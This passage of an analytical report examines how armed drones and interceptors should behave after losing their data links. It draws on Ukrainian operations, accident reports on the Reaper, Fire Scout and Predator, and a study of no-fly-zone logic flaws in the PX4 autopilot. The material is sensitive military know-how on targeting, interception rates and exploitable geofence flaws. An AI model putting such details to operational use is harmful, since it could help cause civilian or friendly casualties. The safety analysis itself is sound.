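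The model also gives a threshold for the age of the evidence about a fixed site. If 2% of military sites pass into civilian use each year and *V*/*H* is 0.05, the threshold is about 2.6 years since the last real check, so a few hours without a link hardly matter. The record behind the Minab strike was more than ten years old. Because a full school makes *H* far more than 20 times *V*, the threshold for that site should have been much shorter than 2.6 years.

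Searches for moving targets are the hardest case, because both *V* and λ are high. Molloy describes an incident near Avdiivka in June 2023 in which a Russian missile missed a Ukrainian rocket launcher that had just fired, and a Lancet chased the launcher. Crews have since learned to drive away as soon as they fire, so a drone that waits even a few minutes for its link may find the launcher gone. Manual control also works badly here, because video can reach the operator two or three seconds late, and a truck at 60 kilometers an hour moves 33 to 50 meters in that time.

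Onboard guidance seems to have made a big difference against such targets. Axe reports that in spring 2026 Ukrainian fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began relentlessly attacking supply convoys up to about 240 kilometers behind the front. On long-range strikes, an operator flies the drone to the target area and onboard systems then take over, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), which cites Ukraine's defense ministry.

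Vehicles on a road are easy to confuse. CSIS describes software that recognizes civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but no camera can reliably show whether a van is carrying ammunition or a family. A commander could reduce the risk by letting drones without a link attack only tanks, launchers and similar vehicles. Many supply trucks would then escape attack, which is probably the biggest drawback of a restrictive default in Ukraine.

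In defense against incoming attack, holding back can let many more weapons through even when it is rare. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that his forces were shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If 100 such drones attacked and lost links prevented a tenth of the interceptions, 28 would get through instead of 20. The relative increase is larger when the defense is better. Molloy gives an interception rate of 92% for Shahed-type drones in May 2026. Losing a tenth of those interceptions would let through 17 in every 100 instead of 8, more than double.

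Many interceptors can also lose their links at the same time. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that restrictions on US satellite services in the autumn showed how much Ukraine depends on them. If every interceptor stopped attacking when a satellite service went down, one outage could leave a whole city open to attack.

An interceptor that keeps attacking after losing its link could destroy a friendly aircraft whose route opened after the last update. That risk is small above a base where no friendly aircraft may fly, and much larger where crewed jets and returning drones pass through. Planners could let interceptors keep working without a satellite link inside a small area closed to all other aircraft. They could also count a short-range radio or cable link to the local air defense crew as contact, if the crew has the current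 airspace order.

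## Whether the fallback action is itself safe

A vehicle that is no longer allowed to attack or stay in its search area still has to go somewhere. When it is not allowed to continue its task, it takes a *fallback action*, such as returning, circling, landing or holding fire. All of these except holding fire depend on a stored map that may be out of date.

Fallback actions also protect different people, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale from less restrictive to more. Locking the weapon protects people near the target. Leaving the area makes room for artillery and helicopters but sends the vehicle through airspace that others may be using. Circling avoids that journey but occupies a block of airspace until the vehicle stops. Landing frees the airspace but poses some risk to people below.

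### A route home across a new artillery zone

In a variant of the invented night, the aircraft loses its link at 03:05, 100 kilometers from the battery's new zone. Airspace staff have not yet approved the zone, so it is not on the aircraft's map. The software follows the usual lost-link procedure and turns the aircraft toward its base, which lies on the far side of the guns. At 03:15 the zone closes to aircraft and the battery opens fire. At 200 kilometers an hour, the aircraft reaches the zone at 03:35. If the zone is 10 kilometers across, the crossing takes three minutes. If the aircraft had kept searching the valley, it would not have come near the guns.

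The shells would probably miss. Suppose six guns fire 54 shells in those three minutes, the shells pass through the aircraft's altitude at random points in the zone, and the aircraft covers 20 square meters seen from above. The zone covers about 78.5 million square meters, so the chance of a hit is about 1 in 73,000. Real shells follow paths similar to one another, so the risk would be much higher on a route through the line of fire and close to zero elsewhere. More likely, somebody would see the aircraft on radar and the battery would stop firing while troops were waiting for artillery support. If staff had opened a helicopter route there instead, the outdated map would have endangered a crew.

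Headquarters can limit the damage because it knows that the link is down. If staff also know the stored route, they can work out when the aircraft will reach the zone. At a ground speed between 180 and 220 kilometers an hour, it would be there sometime between 03:32 and 03:42. The battery could hold its fire for those ten minutes.

### When the aircraft does something else

That calculation fails if the aircraft carries a different route from the one its crew expects. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes such a case, the loss of an MQ-9A Reaper on May 6, 2017. A crew controlling the aircraft by satellite had handed it over to a second crew for landing. The new pilot tried to send it a new lost-link route, saw a message that the station was transmitting the route, and announced that it was sent, but the aircraft never received it.

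Twenty minutes later, another Reaper on the ground, transmitting at high power, drowned out the signal from the aircraft. The landing crew followed the emergency procedure and cut their own command signal, which made the aircraft fly its stored lost-link route. The first crew had set that route and had not deleted the points the aircraft had already passed, so it led away from the airfield, back toward the mission area. For the first several points, the route also kept off the transmitters that the landing crew needed to regain control. The landing crew had already powered down the satellite modem, so nobody could regain control by satellite either. The aircraft ran out of fuel 2 hours and 13 minutes after the signal failed. The loss was $10.3 million, with no reported injuries.

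Leaving old points in the route and switching off the modem early were both common among crews. If the aircraft had sent back the version number of the route in its memory, the crew could have seen the mismatch while they still had a link.

A stored route can also be wrong from the start or become corrupted in flight. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* describes a drone whose map had a reference point in the wrong hemisphere. When its data link failed, it headed out to sea toward a "home" about 1,200 kilometers north of where it had started. Searchers never found it. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes an MQ-1B Predator whose flight computer failed in January 2016. The fault probably corrupted the stored emergency route, and the aircraft flew toward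 the wrong point and altitude until it hit the ground.

In other cases, the software did not carry out the fallback action at all. On August 2, 2010, Navy operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost their link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after takeoff. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it should have returned to base but flew northwest instead. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) quotes a Navy captain as saying it flew 23 miles (37 kilometers) into restricted airspace. FlightGlobal gives the same distance as 20 nautical miles.

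The Navy blamed a software anomaly. According to The Register, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the software abandoned the routine. The operators restored the link from another ground station and landed the helicopter nearby. The helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* mentions no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft. The helicopter broadcast a standard code for lost communications, which alerted air traffic controllers. The Navy restricted flights and developed a software fix.

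Other operators did not get their aircraft back. The Register also mentions a Reaper over Afghanistan that did not follow its fallback procedure and was shot down by a crewed US fighter before it could cross a border. A Predator that lost contact in May 2009 never returned to base, and nobody found a crash site, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

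We can't calculate a failure rate from these accidents. Lost links are routine and most end without incident, so public reports rarely include the successful returns.

### Return, circle, land or continue

| Action | Risk to crewed aircraft | Risk to people below | Risk to the vehicle | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Highest where the route crosses airspace that has changed | Low, but spread along the whole route | Usually low if it has enough fuel and the route is right | Ends it, unless contact returns soon |
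| Circle | Low while staff keep the block clear | Low until fuel runs short | Grows with time, especially near enemy air defenses | Pauses it |
| Land | Low within minutes | Highest in a town | High, from damage or capture | Ends it |
| Continue | Low at first, because others expect it there, then rising as the airspace changes | Low if the weapon is locked | About the same as before the link failed | Preserves most of it |

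Circling gives operators time to restore the link, but the aircraft has to keep enough fuel to get home. If the invented aircraft is 400 kilometers from base, a two-hour flight, and can fly until 08:00, it has to head back by 06:00, and even then it has no spare fuel for wind.

Two British accidents show the danger of landing automatically in a city. CHIRP, a confidential aviation safety reporting program, published part of a report on a police drone over Poole that drifted out of sight in strong wind and lost contact. When its battery ran low, it began to land automatically and hit the wall of a house. In London in 2018, according to the AAIB, the British air accident investigators, a drone's automatic attempt to return home triggered a software error that made it descend in the wrong place and hit a tree. Both drones were small, but a one-ton aircraft that came down on a house in the same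 way could kill the people inside.

Continuing can also be dangerous. *UAV, manoeuvring, north of Reims France, 2006* describes a 45-kilogram drone that flew across Belgium and came closer than the rules allowed to an aircraft that had just taken off near Brussels. The drone came down in France after its engine stopped.

For an aircraft in quiet airspace, the safest course may be to lock the weapon and otherwise fly the published mission, at least until the order expires, because other airspace users already know about that mission. Near a moving front, it seems better to wait briefly in a reserved block of airspace and then return along a route known to airspace staff. Landing makes more sense for a small drone over empty ground that friendly troops hold.

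A ground vehicle can simply stop, but it might stop on the only road to a new clinic or on ground the enemy is about to take.

### Flaws in two open-source autopilots

Fallback software can also fail because of logic flaws, which are hard to find because the software doesn't crash and the vehicle keeps flying but does the wrong thing. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for these flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots.

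The team first traced how each operator command affects the rest of the autopilot's code. A language-model agent used these traces to propose possible flaws, a second agent wrote tests and ran them in a flight simulator, and a third checked the flight logs for the predicted behavior. Two human experts then reviewed the results.

The first agent proposed 428 flaws. The team set aside 235 that depended on hardware such as camera mounts, which the simulator could not reproduce. Of the remaining 193, 46 failed the log check and the experts rejected another 40. Merging two pairs of duplicates left 105 confirmed flaws. More than half, 57, concerned how the autopilots handle the values in commands. Only 8 were failures to enforce a safeguard such as a no-fly zone.

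Three of the team's detailed cases, all in PX4, bear directly on outdated boundaries:

- **A mission not rechecked.** The autopilot checks a mission against its no-fly zones when an operator uploads it. If a new zone arrives later, the autopilot accepts the zone but does not reliably check the loaded mission again, so the drone can fly into it.
- **A return point inside a no-fly zone.** An operator can move the drone's home position during flight, and the autopilot does not consistently check the new position against the zones. The error may appear only much later, when the drone heads home.
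- **A drone trapped between two zones.** After a drone enters a forbidden zone, the recovery software pushes it back out. In a narrow gap, that push can carry it into the zone behind, where the software pushes it forward again.

The first flaw is especially relevant to the clinic and the battery because it occurs while the link is working. The operator sees that the upload succeeded and has no reason to suspect that the drone will ignore the new zone.

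Liang and colleagues do not report whether the developers fixed any of the three. PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* describes a partial fix for the second. In version 1.20, which is newer than the version PX4's release notes label stable (1.18), most types of return plan a path around the known zones. But if the home position lies inside a no-fly zone, no permitted path exists, and the autopilot flies straight there. If the operator has configured a separate response to crossing a boundary, such as ending the flight, that response still applies. The same documentation does not address the recheck of a loaded mission. It does describe how the autopilot handles a drone that is inside a forbidden zone when a return starts. The autopilot sends the drone back to its last recorded position outside one, which might free a trapped drone.

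The team confirmed the flaws only in simulation, and large military aircraft generally run their manufacturers' own software, so the count doesn't indicate how many such flaws a Reaper has. But the Fire Scout incident seems to have involved a similar timing problem. In another PX4 case, a drone's displayed mode changed to "hold" while the drone kept flying toward its next waypoint.

### Loading future times and reserving a way home

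If planners load future boundaries with their start times, the software has to compare each part of the return route with the zones that will be active when the vehicle gets there. Suppose the battery had requested its zone on Monday, and the aircraft had it loaded with a start time of 03:15. At 03:05, a check against only the zones already active would show the return route as clear, while a check against those due to be active at the aircraft's expected arrival time of 03:35 would find the conflict. Loading boundaries in advance doesn't help with a zone that somebody requests after the link has failed.

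Staff can also reserve a return corridor and keep other traffic and artillery out of it. ArduPilot's *Using DO_RETURN_PATH_START Mission Command* describes a simple version of this for a single vehicle. The planner marks part of the mission path as the way home, and a drone in trouble joins it at the nearest point instead of flying directly to its landing site through obstacles or forbidden zones. Joining at the nearest point would also have kept the 2017 Reaper from flying back to the start of its route.

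Keeping a corridor closed all night blocks airspace for much longer than the aircraft needs it. The invented aircraft crosses any 10-kilometer stretch in three minutes, but its flight lasts ten hours, so each stretch would be closed 200 times longer than necessary. Staff could instead plan the corridor in advance and activate it only when the link fails. The batteries along it would have to receive the warning in time, and wide-area jamming could trigger a dozen corridors at once. An enemy who learned where the corridors ran could also place air defenses under them.

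When staff move a corridor, they should keep the old one clear until the aircraft confirms that it has stored the new one. Otherwise, if the link fails during the change, the aircraft could fly home along a route that staff have just opened to artillery fire.

### Margins that grow with age

The software could keep farther away from each boundary as the stored map gets older. If planners start with a margin of *m*₀ and expect the boundary to move at most *s* kilometers an hour, the margin after *t* hours without an update is

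*m*(*t*) = *m*₀ + *s* × *t*

With a starting margin of 0.5 kilometers and a front line that might move 1 kilometer an hour, the aircraft would stay 2 kilometers from the mapped line after an hour and a half. This suits a line that moves gradually but doesn't help with a battery that sets up somewhere new, because the old map has no boundary there to widen.

Growing margins can also block the return route. Suppose the route runs through a 4-kilometer gap between two zones, and both boundaries get this margin. The gap closes after an hour and a half. An aircraft 60 kilometers from the gap needs 18 minutes to reach it, so it has to turn back within 72 minutes of losing contact. Software that does not calculate this deadline could leave the aircraft with no permitted route.

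PX4 already has a version of this problem, though its margins do not grow with age. According to its documentation, a wide margin can cut off part of the permitted area or cover the destination. The autopilot doesn't check for this when an operator uploads the zones. It reports the problem only when a return begins and it can't find a path, and then it flies directly to the destination. A margin meant to keep the vehicle farther from a zone could therefore send it straight through it.

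Planners could avoid this by using different margins for attack and movement. The margin around forbidden targets could grow without limit, because the worst result is that the vehicle cannot attack. The margin for movement should stop growing before it blocks the last route home.

### Checking every route at every update

Rechecking the mission, the home position and every emergency route at each update would address the first two PX4 flaws and would take little computing time. Comparing 50 stretches of route with 100 zones of 20 sides each takes 100,000 simple comparisons, which a modern onboard computer can do in well under a second.

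If the check fails, the operator should hear about it while the link still works. The operator can then choose a new landing site, shorten the mission or ask the battery to wait.

Some autopilots also limit how many zones their route planners can handle. By default, PX4 allows the equivalent of about 12 circular zones when it plans a return, and 25 at most. If an operator uploads more, the autopilot gives a warning and flies any later return directly to the destination. A military map could easily exceed that limit, most likely when the airspace is crowded and a direct flight is most dangerous.

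### Software that blocks forbidden moves

As a further safeguard, a separate program can check each command just before the vehicle carries it out. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, call such a program a *shield*. It replaces any command that would break a safety rule and otherwise interferes as little as possible. In their example, a drone must leave a restricted zone within two time steps and reach its landing site within ten steps once its battery runs low. If the planning software orders the drone to stay in the zone, the shield sends it to a permitted waypoint instead.

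After the shield corrects a command, the planning software may keep issuing commands as if the drone had obeyed the original one. The shield then has to correct those too, possibly without end. Humphrey and colleagues designed their shield to return to the original plan as soon as the operator's later commands allow.

A shield could catch a return point inside a zone that is already on the map, but it could not have protected the invented aircraft from the battery's fire, because that zone was not on its map. Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, list "stale or mismatched maps" among the causes of boundary violations by ground vehicles. But their controller, which they tested in a driving simulator, brakes or steers to keep a vehicle inside a fixed boundary that it treats as correct. If that boundary is outdated, better control only keeps the vehicle within the wrong limits more precisely.

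Safety rules can also conflict. If a new zone blocks the only way to the landing site when the battery is low, no route satisfies both of the rules in the drone example. Planners have to give the software an order of priority before launch. They might let a returning aircraft cross a zone that protects it from shells rather than one that protects a helicopter route, because the main risk in crossing the shelling zone is to the aircraft itself.
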